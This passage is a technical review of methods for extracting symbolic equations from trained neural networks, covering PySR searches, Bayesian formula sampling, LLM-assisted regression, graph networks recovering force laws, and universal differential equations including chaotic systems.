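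They therefore choose the formula with the lowest trajectory error, after discarding any that become unstable in simulation or ignore the input. Another advantage is that this compares the formulas with recorded trajectories from the system instead of with the network's output. The formula they obtained was good enough for their purpose, which did not depend on whether it was the magnet's actual law. In one published example, a specification score that is negative for a violation was −2.13 according to the formula and −2.01 on the simulated magnet.

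The search usually handles each equation separately, so a system with several equations needs one more step. *LLM-ODE* (Ziaei Bideh and Gryak, 2026) forms every combination of formulas from the separate fronts, simulates each combined system, and builds a second front of total complexity against trajectory error. With ten formulas for each of four equations, that is 10,000 systems to simulate. Simulating takes much less computation than searching, but the comparison is less useful for chaotic systems, where the trajectory of a nearly correct equation soon departs from the measured one.

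### Refitting the constants and rounding them

After choosing its two formulas, the Diffrax example refits their constants to the original data with 500 steps of gradient descent through the solver, then rounds each to the nearest 0.01. The constants 1.012 and 1.047 both become 1.00, so refitting must have brought each within 0.005 of the true value.

Rounding works here because the example uses round numbers. A measured growth rate need not be a multiple of 0.01, and rounding can erase a small constant. In several rows of the 1/r² front, the multiplier c is only about 0.01. It would be more sensible to round only when the rounded formula fits the measurements about as well as the refitted one.

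Refitting the constants can sometimes correct a formula that is too long. For example, −1.246(x − 0.027)/(x + 1.219) becomes the true equation, −x/(x + 1), when its three constants are −1, 0 and 1, and a good fit to the trajectories might bring them close to those values.

Becker, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Ordinary Differential Equations with Transformers*, warn that optimising constants through a solver for every formula a method proposes takes a prohibitive amount of computation and is usually very unstable. The Diffrax example is a far easier problem because it optimises the constants of only one formula, and they start within 5% of the right values.

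### Probabilities for formulas

A Pareto front doesn't show how likely each formula is to be right. *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (Strouwen, 2026) replaces the evolutionary search with one that samples formulas in proportion to their probability. The prior favours short formulas because nodes deeper in a formula's tree are less likely to be operations, with a probability of 0.9 at the top node and 0.55 one level down. The likelihood measures how closely a formula matches the output of a trained network. A random walk moves from tree to tree by small edits, such as swapping an operation or growing a branch. It tends to accept edits that raise the probability and sometimes accepts ones that lower it, at rates that make it visit each formula in proportion to its probability. This method, called reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo, also allows for trees with different numbers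 of constants.

Strouwen tried it on a predator–prey model in which a network replaced the interaction terms, −0.9xy for the prey and 0.8xy for the predators. Of ten sampled formulas for the prey term, eight reduce to −xy, written in four different ways, and one is −0.89xy − 0.20. The last is a sum of separate terms in x and y, with no product. For the predators, six of the ten are xy. The samples agree strongly on the product but are less informative about the constants, since most omit them. This is likely because the prior favors short formulas and allows a fairly large misfit.

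A more revealing test used a simulated bioreactor, where microbes grow at a rate that depends on the concentration of their food, s. The true rate is a·s/(K + s), which rises steeply and then levels off. Strouwen compared a feeding schedule designed to reveal this function with a random one. With the designed schedule, nearly all of the ten most likely formulas were ratios of the right general kind, and their curves lay close to the true one. With the random schedule, the ten formulas looked nothing like each other, and none had the right shape. The full spread is wider in both cases, since these are the ten best formulas and not a random sample. PySR's kind of search would have returned a front for both schedules, with no comparable warning for the random one.

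These probabilities are calculated as if the network's output were correct. If the network is wrong in a region where its output looks smooth and simple, the sampled formulas can agree closely with each other and all be wrong. Strouwen originally meant to compare formulas directly with the measurements, but solving a differential equation for every proposed tree was too slow. The random walk also works less well as formulas get longer.

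Other papers change how formulas are sampled. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* (2025) evolves a population of formulas so that each appears with the right probability, because a single random walk can get stuck when several very different formulas are plausible. In *Deep Variational Inference Symbolic Regression*, Butterworth and Grigorian (2026) train a neural network to generate formulas and constants with the right probabilities. The network recovers the true distribution in simple settings.

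### Transformers and language models

Newer methods use what a model has learned from other equations instead of searching blindly. Becker and colleagues generated more than 3 million differential equations in one variable, solved them from various starting points, and trained a transformer to output the equation that produced a given trajectory. Processing a new trajectory then takes only a few passes through the model. The transformer represents each constant as a weighted average of values on a fixed grid. If 1 and 2 were neighbours on the grid, for example, 1.3 would be represented by 1 with weight 0.7 and 2 with weight 0.3. ODEFormer, a later transformer, handles systems of several variables.

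Ziaei Bideh and Gryak keep the evolutionary search but use a general-purpose language model for mutation and crossover. At each step the model receives eight formulas, sorted from worst to best, and proposes three better ones with placeholders for the constants. An ordinary optimiser then fills in the constants. The prompts leave out the variable names and the nature of the system so that the model cannot recall a famous equation. On 91 simulated systems with up to four variables, this approach found good formulas more efficiently than PySR and produced better fronts.

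The PySR runs in that comparison were very small. They used 4 populations of 20 formulas and 3 mutation cycles per iteration, where the default is 380. By the definitions in PySR's documentation, that is about 5,000 mutations for each equation, against roughly 3 million in a default run. The language model proposed about 2,400 formulas. The result is good evidence that its proposals are better than the same number of random edits. It is much weaker evidence that the method beats PySR given the same computing time, since a random edit takes almost no time to compute compared with a language model's proposal.

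*LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role, which is to choose the operations that PySR may use in its search for formulas. The program simulates the resulting candidates from many starting states and requests a new trajectory from one where their predictions differ most. If two candidates predict trajectories a distance d apart, at least one of them must be wrong by d/2 or more, so the new data are likely to count against at least one candidate. On ODEBench, a standard collection of simulated systems, up to 70.8% of the recovered equations had the right form, ignoring the values of the constants. The figure for SINDy was 20.1%, but SINDy could not request data, so the gap does not measure the language model's contribution alone.

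None of these methods starts from a trained network. Becker and colleagues' transformer and ODEFormer take trajectories as input, LLM-ODE estimates derivatives from trajectories by finite differences, and LLM-ACES queries a simulator. PySR's evolutionary search has been the usual choice for distillation, but a language model could also propose formulas for a network's outputs. A trained neural ODE could replace the simulator in LLM-ACES, since it also returns a trajectory from any starting state, but the extra trajectories would then show only which formula agrees best with the network.

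## Designing the network so that one part holds one law

A system of interacting bodies usually has too many variables for a direct symbolic search. Six particles moving in a plane, for example, have 24 position and velocity components, plus their masses. Cranmer and colleagues built the network from separate functions with few inputs each, so that they could search for one formula at a time.

### Two small searches instead of one large one

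Suppose a quantity z depends on 100 objects through

z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀))

and both f and g are unknown. A direct search has data only on the x's and z, so it cannot test a candidate for g without also having a candidate for f. With a billion candidates for each, there are 10¹⁸ pairs to consider.

A network can be built with the same structure, using one small network to represent f and another to represent g. After training, one can feed any x into the second network and record the output, which gives a table of inputs and outputs for g alone. The same procedure gives a table for f. Searching for f and g separately then covers two billion candidates in total, 500 million times fewer than searching for both together.

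An evolutionary search never tries every candidate, so these numbers only illustrate the scale of the problem. But Cranmer and colleagues also tested direct search by giving Eureqa, a commercial program based on Schmidt and Lipson's search, the features of every particle in a six-body simulation with a 1/r² force. Its formula for the horizontal acceleration of particle 2 fitted the data badly and contained coordinates of particles 1, 4 and 6 but none of particle 2.

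### A graph network for particles

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which treats each particle as a node and each pair of particles as an edge. It computes the acceleration of particle i in three steps:

1. For every other particle j, an edge function φᵉ takes the features of both particles (position, velocity, mass and charge) and returns a list of numbers called a message.
2. The network adds up all the messages to particle i, component by component.
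3. A node function φᵛ takes the features of particle i and the summed message, and returns the acceleration.

Both functions are ordinary neural networks with two hidden layers of 300 units, and every pair of particles uses the same edge function. The steps resemble Newtonian mechanics, in which one computes the force from each neighbour, adds the forces and divides by the mass. But the training loss compares only the predicted accelerations with the simulated ones, so it does not require any component of a message to be a force. A message may have 100 components, while a force in a plane has two.

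### Why the messages should be forces

Cranmer and colleagues sketch a proof that, under certain conditions, the messages must be linear transformations of the true forces, such as rotated or stretched versions. They assume that the forces on a particle add up, that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and that messages have as many components as forces. They also ignore mass, so acceleration equals net force.

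Let particle i have features vᵢ. If its only neighbour is a, which exerts a force f_a and sends a message e_a, perfect prediction means

φᵛ(vᵢ, e_a) = f_a

With a second neighbour, b, both the messages and the forces add:

φᵛ(vᵢ, e_a + e_b) = f_a + f_b

Replacing each force on the right using the one-neighbour equation gives

φᵛ(vᵢ, e_a + e_b) = φᵛ(vᵢ, e_a) + φᵛ(vᵢ, e_b)

A continuous function with this property is linear, so the node function multiplies the summed message by some matrix A(vᵢ). If messages and forces have the same number of components, the matrix is square. If it also has an inverse, then e_a = A(vᵢ)⁻¹f_a.

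With 100-component messages, the matrix has no inverse, and a message can contain numbers that the node function ignores. The sum of these messages might hold enough detail to work out where each neighbour is. The node function could then compute the forces itself, and no message would need to resemble a force. The proof also fails if a third particle changes the force between the other two, because the forces then no longer add.

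The experiments did not satisfy the assumption about any number of particles, because the simulations had either four or eight. This matters little. If every message contains the same extra constant b, a particle with three neighbours receives an extra 3b, which the node function can learn to subtract. Many of the recovered formulas end in a meaningless constant of this kind.

A larger gap in the proof is that the matrix may depend on the features of the receiving particle. For example, it could be a rotation that changes with the particle's position, and then no single formula in the separations would describe the messages. Only experiments can show whether trained networks learn such a matrix.

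### Tests on simulated particles

Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles under six kinds of force, in two and three dimensions, and trained the network in four ways. The standard variant had messages with 100 components. The bottleneck variant had as many components as the simulation had dimensions. The L1 variant had 100 components but added a penalty on their absolute size, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero. The KL variant replaced each of its 100 components with a random draw from a normal distribution and penalised any departure of that distribution from a standard normal, so the penalty fell only on components that carried information.

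To test whether the messages were forces, the group took the two or three most active components and fitted each with a linear combination of the true force components. They measured the fit with R², where 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
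| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Spring, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Spring, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |
| Charge, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charge, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |

Prediction error does not reveal these differences. For the 1/r force in two dimensions, the standard and bottleneck networks had test errors of 0.077 and 0.069. For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest error of the four, yet its messages had almost no linear relationship to the forces. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a review, credits the combination of graph networks and a sparsity constraint with making laws readable, but a sparsity penalty was not enough in the charge experiments.

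When the messages are forces, the formulas are easy to recognise. For springs in two dimensions, Eureqa's formula for the main message component of the L1 network was

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

This is very nearly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical components of a spring force that is zero when the distance r is 1. For the 1/r² force in three dimensions, the bottleneck network gave m₂(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)/r³, where m₂ is the mass of the sending particle.

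A third example is less convincing because the paper describes the simulation inconsistently. It describes a force that is zero below r = 2 and grows as r² beyond it, and the recovered formula has the same form, including the switch at r = 2. But the appendix gives the potential as (r − 1)², which produces a force that grows only linearly. If the appendix is right, the formula has the wrong dependence on distance.

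Across the eight combinations in the table, symbolic regression recovered the law from every bottleneck network, six L1 networks, four KL networks and none of the standard ones. The L1 failures were the two charge systems. The KL successes include springs in three dimensions, but the paper also prints a failed formula for that case, 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which omits the rest length. The formula came from Eureqa, while the counts come from PySR, so whether the law can be recovered from a poorly constrained network may depend on which program does the search.

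### Pruning the messages during training

Choosing the size of the bottleneck requires knowing how many components the force has, which is obvious for particles in a plane but may not be in other systems. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026), which extends the method to partial differential equations, limits the messages between neighbouring points to one or two components on the general assumption that local interactions are low-dimensional.

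Tan and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional experiments with a variant that shortens the messages during training. At intervals, the program passes 10,240 validation examples through the edge function and sets the components that vary least to zero. Pruning ends 65% of the way through training, and the remaining components adjust afterwards. Tan and colleagues say this removes the need to know the dimension in advance, but they also say that pruning continues until the number of components matches the system's dimension. A user with an unfamiliar system would therefore still need a rule for when to stop, and could stop when removing another component makes the predictions noticeably worse.

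The pruned networks predicted about as well as the bottleneck networks, with errors of 0.28 versus 0.25 for the 1/r force and 23.8 versus 25.3 for the 1/r² force. The next table shows how many of the two main message components yielded the correct form.

| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
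| Spring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The counting is generous. Both spring formulas from the standard network contain only Δy, so together they say nothing about the horizontal force. One formula from the pruned charge network is

q₁q₂(Δx − 0.033) / (r²(r + 0.036)) + 0.086

which counts as a success despite three spurious constants.

Bottleneck and pruned networks succeeded every time, and the bottleneck results agree with the earlier paper's. Results for the other variants are less consistent. Cranmer and colleagues recovered the 1/r force from KL networks but not the 1/r² force, and Tan and colleagues found the reverse. The standard network never succeeded in the earlier experiments but yielded half of its components in the later ones. Whether messages hold a readable law seems to depend partly on chance when they are not firmly constrained.

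### The receiver's missing mass

In these simulations, the 1/r and 1/r² forces are proportional to both masses, but the recovered formulas contain only m₂, the sender's mass. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge function can return either the force or the acceleration. Suppose a particle of mass 2 receives a message from a particle of mass 3 at distance 1. The 1/r² force is 2 × 3 = 6, and the resulting acceleration is 6 / 2 = 3. The edge function can return 6, which the node function divides by 2, or it can return 3, which the node function leaves unchanged. Both networks predict the same acceleration for every arrangement of particles, so acceleration data cannot distinguish them.

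The proof allows this because the matrix A(vᵢ) may or may not contain 1/m₁. In the first table, "true force" must mean the force per unit of receiver mass, because messages that lack m₁ could not match the full force with an R² of 1.000 when masses vary widely.

The reverse is true for charges and springs, where the acceleration depends on mass but the force does not. The published formulas for these systems contain no mass, so the edge function learned the force. In each case the network learned the quantity that depends on fewer variables, perhaps because it is easier to learn, though neither paper tests this.

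Either version is enough to predict motion, but the version without m₁ is wrong as a statement of the law of gravitation. In the example, it gives the two particles pulls of 3 and 2, when the real forces are 6 in each direction. Requiring equal and opposite messages would therefore rule out accelerations.

### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, imposed this requirement on a graph network that they trained on the motions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). The training data were 30 years of positions and velocities at half-hour intervals, with three more years kept for validation. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the edge function computes one vector, which the network applies to one body and reverses for the other. The network then adds up the vectors for each body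 and divides the sum by a trainable number that represents the body's mass. Multiplying all the forces and masses by the same factor would not change the predicted accelerations, so the researchers fixed the Sun's mass at 1.

Nobody gave the network the other masses. It learned them along with the edge function, with an average error of about 9.1%. PySR then searched for a formula using 500 samples of the edge function's inputs and outputs, and the highest-scoring candidate was

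F = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies, r its length and G a fitted constant close to the true one. This is Newton's law of gravitation, with both masses present.

Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with the formula and learned the masses again, which reduced the average error to about 1.6%. The masses that remained inaccurate mostly belonged to bodies with little influence on others, such as Mercury, Venus and the small moon Nereid. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so it can be inferred only from the motion of the body's neighbours.

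The formula also predicted better than the network it came from. The network's error in predicting the next acceleration was only about 0.2%, but its simulated orbits began to drift after several months. The formula stayed accurate for longer even with the original masses. With the new masses, it matched Newtonian gravity using the correct masses over the three validation years.

The positions that Lemos and colleagues call real observations came from NASA's Horizons system, which supplies orbits that astronomers have calculated by fitting a gravitational model to observations. The data are therefore much smoother than telescope measurements, and astronomers had already used the law of gravitation to produce them. The experiment is still harder than the simulations with known masses, because the forces span many orders of magnitude and the smaller bodies are missing. But it is weaker evidence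 of how the method would perform on raw measurements.

### Networks that learn an energy

Forces are not the only quantities that add up over pairs, since energies do too. In Hamiltonian mechanics, a single function H gives the total energy in terms of positions q and momenta p, and its derivatives give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

A Hamiltonian network learns H and obtains the motion by differentiating it. Whatever function it learns, the exact solution conserves that function. Cranmer and colleagues built a "flattened" version in which H is a sum of one term for each particle and one for each pair. Energy is a single number, so there is no message length to choose and no mixture of directions to untangle. For charged particles, the search gave the pair term as

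0.0019q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143q₁ − 0.00112q₁q₂

Only the first part depends on position, and it has the form of the true potential. The rest disappears on differentiation, so it doesn't affect the motion. In three dimensions, this network predicted springs more accurately than the L1 network (an error of 0.010 against 0.090) but charges less accurately (3.5 against 0.94).

Real machines lose energy to friction, which this design excludes. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) measured the effect of friction on Lagrangian networks, which also derive the motion from energies but use velocities in place of momenta. On a simulated double pendulum without friction, a plain Lagrangian network was about as good as their dissipative one. When the simulation included 5% of the friction in their laboratory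 pendulum, the plain network did no better than a black-box neural ODE, although the friction torque averaged only about 1/50,000 of the gravitational torque.

Their design learns three functions and combines them in the standard equation for a mechanical system:

M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) + ∇V(q) = τ − D(q, q̇)q̇

Here q lists the joint angles, and dots denote rates of change. M describes inertia, c follows from M, V is the potential energy, τ is the torque the motors apply, and D describes friction. The network can only produce matrices D for which friction removes energy from any motion and vanishes at rest.

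Seabourne and Cicirello prove that this makes the separation unique, given exact torques for every combination of position, velocity and acceleration. How the torque changes with acceleration determines M, and therefore c. Friction is zero when the machine is at rest, so the remaining torque gives the slope of V. When the machine moves, any torque not explained by these terms must be friction. The separation is not unique if the friction term is unrestricted, because the network could set V to zero and put all of gravity into "friction". The proof does not cover finite, noisy data or motion without applied forces. For example, doubling M, V and D together does not change the motion of a freely swinging pendulum.

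On 73 minutes of measurements from an industrial robot arm with six joints, the network predicted the motor torques with an average R² of 88.8%. A black-box network scored 88.1%. A Lagrangian network with an unrestricted extra force scored 74.4%, and one without friction scored 57.5%. Seabourne and Cicirello then fitted M, V and the friction force separately, using SINDy's thresholded least squares. Replacing M and V with polynomials lowered the score only to 88.4%. Also replacing the friction network with a constant and a linear term for each joint lowered it to 81.5%.

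A single black-box network would not have shown that friction was the part that was hard to express as a simple formula. The polynomials are still approximations, because the true M and V of a robot arm consist mainly of sines and cosines. Seabourne and Cicirello chose polynomials to make the model fast, so the result is a compact substitute for the network but does not recover the arm's equations.

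### Whether the designer has put the physics in by hand

All these designs contain a good deal of physics before training starts, so Hillar and Sommer's objection to Schmidt and Lipson's search could be raised against them too. Lemos and colleagues built in Newton's second and third laws. Their network received only relative positions, and they rotated the training data at random so that no direction was special. They also supplied the distance between the bodies as an input to the formula search. This left the method to find how the force depends on the distance and the two masses. The experiment therefore tested only whether the method could find a missing force law when the rest of the mechanics was known, although the abstract says the method can discover "unknown laws".

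Lemos and colleagues largely accept this, writing that their result was possible only because of such assumptions and that no method can discover a theory without making some. In the experiments on simulated particles, however, the same graph network with the same assumptions yielded a spring law from one set of data and a 1/r² law from another, so the assumptions cannot have determined the answer. Networks without such assumptions can also fail to learn a single law. Tan and colleagues point to transformers that predicted planetary motion accurately but implied a different force law for each sample.

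Building in the wrong physics is a more serious problem. A network that must conserve energy will distort its other terms to fit friction, and one whose messages must be equal and opposite cannot represent forces that are not equal and opposite. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, studied such forces between plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre across, floating in an argon plasma. Ions streaming past each sphere leave a wake beneath it, which acts on the other spheres. The forces between two spheres at different heights are therefore unequal, and no exact formula for them is known.

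Yu and colleagues tracked between 9 and 18 spheres in each of five experiments and trained three networks together. One gives the force between two spheres, another the force from the surroundings, and the third the drag from the gas. They assumed that spheres interact in pairs, that the horizontal part of the force between two spheres points along the line between them, and that drag is proportional to velocity. They did not assume that two spheres exert equal and opposite forces on each other. For two nearly identical spheres at different heights, the learned force on one was about twice that on the other at the shortest distance.

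The model's R² on held-out data was above 0.99 in every experiment. Yu and colleagues point out that this shows only that the sum of the three forces is right, since an error in one network could cancel an error in another. They gave the networks as few shared inputs as possible, then tested the individual networks by estimating each sphere's mass in two ways, and the two estimates agreed. One estimate comes from the drag network, because theory relates drag to a sphere's size. The other comes from the pair network, which learns force divided by the receiver's mass. Two spheres at equal heights should exert equal forces on each other, so the ratio of the network's outputs for the pair gives the ratio of their masses.

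They did not search for a new formula. Instead, they fitted the learned force between spheres at equal heights with a standard expression for charges in a plasma,

(A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ)

where ρ is the horizontal distance, A depends on the charges and λ sets the range of the force. The fit was good but had visible systematic errors, which they attribute to the wakes. It also contradicted a common assumption. Theory usually treats λ as a property of the plasma alone, but the fitted values were larger for larger spheres.

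## Recovering the missing terms of a partly known equation

Scientists often know part of an equation already. An ecologist may have measured how fast prey multiply without predators and how fast predators die without prey, but not know how the two species affect each other. A universal differential equation (UDE) keeps the known terms and puts a neural network in place of the unknown ones:

ds/dt = f(s) + U(s; θ)

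Here, s is the state, f contains the known terms, and U is a network with weights θ. U is trained through a solver, as with a neural ODE. After training, we only need to find a formula for U, which is usually simpler than the full right-hand side.

### Predators and prey with unknown interactions

Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, demonstrated the method on a simulated predator–prey system:

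dx/dt = 1.3x − 0.9xy

dy/dt = −1.8y + 0.8xy

They treated 1.3x and −1.8y as known and replaced both interaction terms with one network, which takes x and y as inputs and has fewer than 100 weights. They trained it on 31 measurements of each population between t = 0 and t = 3, less than one full cycle, with noise of 5% of the mean. In a harder version, they had 61 measurements of the prey but only 6 of the predators, with 1% noise, and did not know the predators' death rate.

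After training, Rackauckas and colleagues evaluated the network at states along the trajectory and ran a sparse regression on its outputs. The regression removed every candidate term except xy from both equations. They report the constants as 0.924 and 0.815, within 3% of the true values, but do not say which data set produced them. They then ran the completed equations to t = 20, and the forecast stayed close to the true populations.

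The forecast is an easier test than it looks, because the constants the method had to find mainly set the sizes of the populations. If u = 0.8x and v = 0.9y, the equations become du/dt = 1.3u − uv and dv/dt = −1.8v + uv, with no interaction constants left. The timing of the cycles depends mostly on 1.3 and 1.8, which the method already had.

The same kind of regression failed when they applied it directly to the data. They tried four ways of interpolating between the six predator measurements, and none of the resulting predator equations contained xy. One was 2.19x² − 0.64x³ + 0.05x⁴ − 0.01y⁴. But the UDE had an advantage because it started with half of the terms and did not need estimated derivatives. A fairer test of the network's contribution would subtract the known terms from the estimated derivatives and run the regression on what is left.

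The method was also not very reliable. Rackauckas and colleagues repeated the first version 500 times with noise between 0.1% and 5%, and it recovered the right terms in 50.4% ± 25.7% of the 498 runs that finished. In most of the failures they show, the fit looked good to the eye. They had not tuned the network or cleaned the data, so a careful user might do better.

The regression step can also fail, even when the network is accurate. In an older run of the SciML tutorial, which uses the same system but a different range of penalties, the regression gave the prey term as −0.7 − 0.2y − 0.2xy. Refitting the constants to the network's outputs shrank the first two to −0.009 and 0.0005 and changed the third to −0.897, which showed that only xy belonged in the prey term.

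Rackauckas and colleagues also tested the method on real data, the Hudson Bay records of hares and lynx from 1900 to 1920. They assumed that hares multiply and lynx die at constant rates per animal, and the regression again selected the product of the two populations. This agrees with the textbook model, but the assumed terms came from that model too, and nobody knows the true law for these animals.

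When a known term has an unknown constant, as in the harder version above, the network can take over part of that term. For example, −1.8y + 0.8xy equals −1.5y + (0.8xy − 0.3y), where the network supplies the part in brackets. *On Neural Differential Equations* mentions penalising the size of the network so that it contributes only where necessary. This does not guarantee the right death rate. Over a complete cycle the predators return to their starting number, so the multiple of y that best fits dy/dt is zero, and the network's output is smallest when the death rate is set to zero.

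UDEs can also describe quantities that vary in space. Rackauckas and colleagues simulated a population of density ρ that grows and spreads along a line:

∂ρ/∂t = ρ(1 − ρ) + 0.01 ∂²ρ/∂x²

The model used one network for the growth at each point and a filter with three weights for the exchange between neighbouring points. The trained filter had weights in the ratio 1, −2, 1, the standard approximation to a second derivative. In a run with 2.5% noise, regression on the growth network gave ρ − ρ². Separating growth from exchange made this regression easy, because growth depends on a single variable.

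### How gradients pass through the solver

To adjust the weights, the training program has to work out how each one affects the predicted trajectory. Take a system with one variable and a solver that uses Euler steps of length h:

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + h[f(sₖ) + U(sₖ; θ)]

A small change in a weight changes U at every step. At step k this shifts the next state by h ∂U/∂θ. Each later step j then multiplies the shift by 1 + h(f′(sⱼ) + U′(sⱼ)), where the primes denote derivatives with respect to the state. If Mₖ is the product of these factors over all the steps after step k, the effect on the final state is

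∂s_N/∂θ = Σₖ h Mₖ ∂U(sₖ; θ)/∂θ

The known terms have no weights to train, but they still affect the gradient because f′ appears in every factor.

Doing this calculation forwards takes a separate pass for each weight. Training programs usually start from the last state and work backwards, updating M one step at a time, so a single pass gives the gradient for all the weights. The backward pass needs the states from the forward simulation. The adjoint method of Chen and colleagues recomputes them by solving the equation backwards, but this can be unstable. For example, solutions of dx/dt = −10x shrink quickly forwards in time, so rounding errors grow about 22,000-fold per time unit when the equation is solved backwards. Rackauckas and colleagues found that solving backwards diverged on their examples with spatial variation, while a version of the adjoint method that interpolates the stored forward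 solution did not.

Chaotic systems cause a more basic difficulty, because nearby trajectories separate exponentially and M grows with them. The Lyapunov time is how long a small gap takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). It is about 10 time units for the Rössler system, a standard chaotic system with three variables, so a small shift grows by a factor of about 5 × 10⁸ over 200 time units. The gradient is then enormous and is a poor guide to which change in the weights would improve the whole fit. The solver's errors grow just as fast, so even the correct equation will not reproduce a long chaotic record.

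Long records of ordinary oscillations are also difficult to fit, because a small error in frequency eventually puts the model out of phase with the data. If the data follow a sine wave of amplitude 1, a model with the right amplitude but random phase has a mean squared error of 1. A flat line at the average has an error of only 0.5, so training can settle on it. Chesebro, Hofmann and colleagues found that a standard UDE trained on the Rössler system typically converged to the mean of the time series.

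### Steering a chaotic model towards the data

Chesebro, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations*, avoid the problem by pulling the simulated trajectory towards the measurements during training. This borrows from the prediction-error method, an established way of fitting constants in control engineering. For the Rössler system they took two equations as known and trained a network for the third:

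dx/dt = −y − z

dy/dt = U(x, y, z; θ) + K(y_data − y)

dz/dt = 0.22 + z(x − 14)

The true second equation is dy/dt = x + 0.2y. The gain K sets the strength of the pull, and y_data is a straight-line interpolation between measurements.

The correction cannot make a wrong equation fit noise-free data perfectly. If the model matches the data exactly, y_data − y is zero, so the correction vanishes and the trajectory also solves the equation without it. Likewise, any equation that fits perfectly without the correction still fits perfectly with it. The correction changes only how the loss varies among imperfect equations.

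A one-variable approximation shows how to choose K. Let e be the gap between the simulated and true states, λ the rate at which chaos widens it, and δ the error in the learned rate of change. Then

de/dt = (λ − K)e + δ

With λ = 0.1 and no correction, the gap grows exponentially. With K = 0.25 it settles at δ/0.15, or about 6.7δ, so the loss falls steadily as the equation improves. With K = 2.5 it settles at about 0.4δ, and the squared error is 256 times smaller than with K = 0.25 for the same δ. The larger correction hides most of the network's error, and with noisy data it also feeds the noise into the simulation. Chesebro and colleagues therefore recommend a gain just above λ, and values from 0.18 to 0.25 worked well for the Rössler system. The threshold K = λ is exact only when the gap is small and every variable is measured and corrected.

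With K = 0.25, thresholded least squares on the trained network's outputs gave dy/dt = 1.01x + 0.17y. Refitting the constants made them match the true values to three decimal places, and the equation then predicted the system well beyond the training period. The training included measurements of y, which supplied the correction, so only the equation for y was hidden, although Chesebro and colleagues describe y itself as a hidden state.

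Their next test was a chaotic electrical circuit, in dimensionless form:

dx/dt = z

dy/dt = 1.25x² − z − 1

dz/dt = y − x − 0.5z

The circuit has been built, but the data appear to be simulated from its equations. The second equation was unknown, and the measurements of x had noise five times as large as the signal. The method recovered the right terms for dy/dt, but with inaccurate constants. Sparse regression applied directly to the noisy data failed at all five penalty settings, and none of its equations contained x².

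This result is less surprising than it seems given the noise in x. In the first equation, x is the accumulated total of z, which the instruments measured well, so the model could infer x from z with little use of the noisy measurements of x. The direct regression had to use those measurements. The experiment is good evidence that known equations help, but it does not show that the method can find an equation when every variable is as noisy as x.

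The third application was to a population of 1,000 simulated neurons. An existing set of four equations describes the average activity of such a population if every neuron connects to every other. In the cortex, only about 1–5% of possible connections exist, and researchers disagree about how to correct the equations for this. Chesebro and colleagues added one learned term to the equation for average firing rate and another to the equation for average voltage. They trained on only these two of the four variables, because experiments can usually measure them.

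They trained with a gain of 0.3 for 40,000 iterations and then lowered it gradually to 0.1, below which the fit stopped improving. For a network with half of its possible connections, the regression gave nine correction terms, including one proportional to the square of the synaptic activity. The constants need retuning for other densities. A UDE trained on densities from 30% to 90% still reproduced the activity at 5%, though the frequency shifted slightly.

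The learned model predicts that sparser networks oscillate faster and are less synchronised. Recordings from three brain regions, two in rats and one in humans, ranked in the expected order of synchrony. The recordings also differed in species, task and electrodes, and nobody had measured connection density, so Chesebro and colleagues call this a consistency check. They also warn against reading the nine terms as biological mechanisms, since other terms could also fit the sampled trajectories.

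They are similarly careful not to claim that the formula explains the network, which remains as hard to interpret as before. They describe the regression as a "sparsifying projection" of the learned term because it keeps the part that a few candidate terms can express and discards the rest. They therefore run the resulting equations without the correction and compare the output with the system's behaviour.

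The approach depends on accurate known terms. If a constant in a known equation is slightly wrong, training can produce a slightly wrong result for the unknown equation, and a larger gain makes this more likely.

### States that nobody measured

A missing equation can belong to a variable that has no measurements at all. Grigorian, George and Arridge (2024), in *Learning Governing Equations of Unobserved States in Dynamical Systems*, simulated a food chain of three species:

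dx/dt = x − xy

dy/dt = −y + xy − yz

dz/dt = −z + yz

They removed the measurements of y, replaced its equation with a network, and trained the network on 40 measurements each of x and z, covering less than half a cycle. These data are enough because the known equations contain y. Rearranging the first one gives y = 1 − (dx/dt)/x, so the growth rate of x determines the population of the middle species.

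When trained on noisy data, networks with different starting weights gave different outputs, so Grigorian and colleagues trained ten and ran PySR on their average output. For comparison, they trained twenty networks, ran a separate search on each, and averaged the constants of the resulting formulas.

| Noise | Search on the average output | Average of separate searches |
|---|---|---|
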